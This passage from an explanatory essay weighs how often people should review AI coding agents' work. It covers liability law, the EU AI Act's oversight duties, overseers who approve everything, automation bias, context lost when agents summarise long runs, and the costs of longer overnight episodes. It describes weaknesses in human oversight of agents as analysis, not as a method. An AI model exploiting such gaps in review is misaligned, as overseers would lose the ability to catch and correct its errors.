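Customers who run software that their business depends on want control over what agents do to it. In a survey by Gearset, which sells release tools, trust in AI was 82% for building software and 58% for releasing it. GitLab found that 84% of developers and technology buyers saw governing AI-written code after it is created as the biggest challenge. Both findings come from a TechRadar article by a Gearset executive, and both companies sell products that address these concerns. Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence of what large customers expect. It gave enterprise administrators extra time before changing their default, lets them switch auto mode off, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

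Liability would make the firm that chose the interval bear the cost of errors. In the example in which customers bore $600 of each $1,000 error, a contract that made the firm repay them would raise its cost of reviewing nothing from $780 to $1,951, and the firm would buy the reviews for $1,133. The law already does part of this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals, so a company would still depend on its contract if its agent supplier destroyed its business records.

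The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. People overseeing them must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, intervene and override it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it's wrong. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Ordinary programming isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties wouldn't cover the invented job in any case.

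The duty also sets no review interval. A company could appoint an overseer who has the power to stop the system but approves everything. Mitchell and colleagues make a related complaint that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do, with little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Anthropic argues against the most obvious way of tightening the rule, which is to require a person to approve every action. It says this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experiment with the testers supports it. A rule requiring companies to show how many planted errors their overseers catch would be harder to satisfy by approving everything.

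### The case for longer episodes

Commercial pressure isn't the only reason people ask for longer episodes. One advantage of longer episodes is that they need fewer handoffs, so the system should lose less of what the agent has learned about the job.

This holds as long as the whole episode fits in the agent's context window. In a longer run, the agent has to carry information from one window to the next. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max condenses its history whenever the window is nearly full and continues from the shortened version until the task is done. OpenAI says that each summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. An eight-hour run may therefore pass through as many summaries as two four-hour episodes, and no person reads them. Astra can instead keep notes across windows and search the earlier ones, which should reduce the loss, but a chain of short episodes could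 keep a searchable record too. The pause at OpenAI also showed that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, until it trained the new model to do better.

A rested reviewer might also do better with a few thorough reviews than with many hurried ones, but Anthropic's figures give this only limited support. Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, and testers got worse as the prompts piled up. These are small approvals, and a user may see dozens or hundreds of them a day. A reviewer working on five-hour episodes does at most 19 reviews in a shift, so the results can't show that she would do better with five. A rejected plan also isn't necessarily a caught error, because the user may just want something else. The figures better support having a person read the plan before an episode starts, whatever the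 episode's length.

Other evidence points the other way. The reviewers at Cisco found fewer defects per line when they had more to read. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who seldom intervene lose the skill and situational knowledge they need when something goes wrong. They trace the idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as an irony of automation. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from developers' own reports, so the size of the effect for agents is unknown. They add that the damage could spread through training if developers use inattentive people's approvals as a signal of good work.

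The best argument for long episodes is probably that agents otherwise sit idle. The figure in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, comes from a study Anthropic did of its own staff in October. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, objects that measuring idle time by the clock counts a person who goes home for the night as a bottleneck. Office hours alone could produce a figure of that size. If an agent runs one-hour episodes and its reviewer always responds immediately, but only from nine to five on weekdays, the agent works 35 of the week's 168 hours and is idle 79% of the time.

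Longer episodes gain most overnight. If the agent in the invented job starts at six in the evening and its reviewer returns at nine the next morning, a five-hour episode has a 78% chance of being free of errors and yields 3.9 hours of accepted work on average, at about $24 per accepted hour including the review. If the agent works all 15 hours, the chance falls to 47%, but the average yield rises to 7.1 hours, at about $32 each. For a project with a deadline, it may be sensible to pay a third more per accepted hour to get nearly twice as much accepted work by morning, provided that the agent can't take irreversible actions while everyone is asleep.
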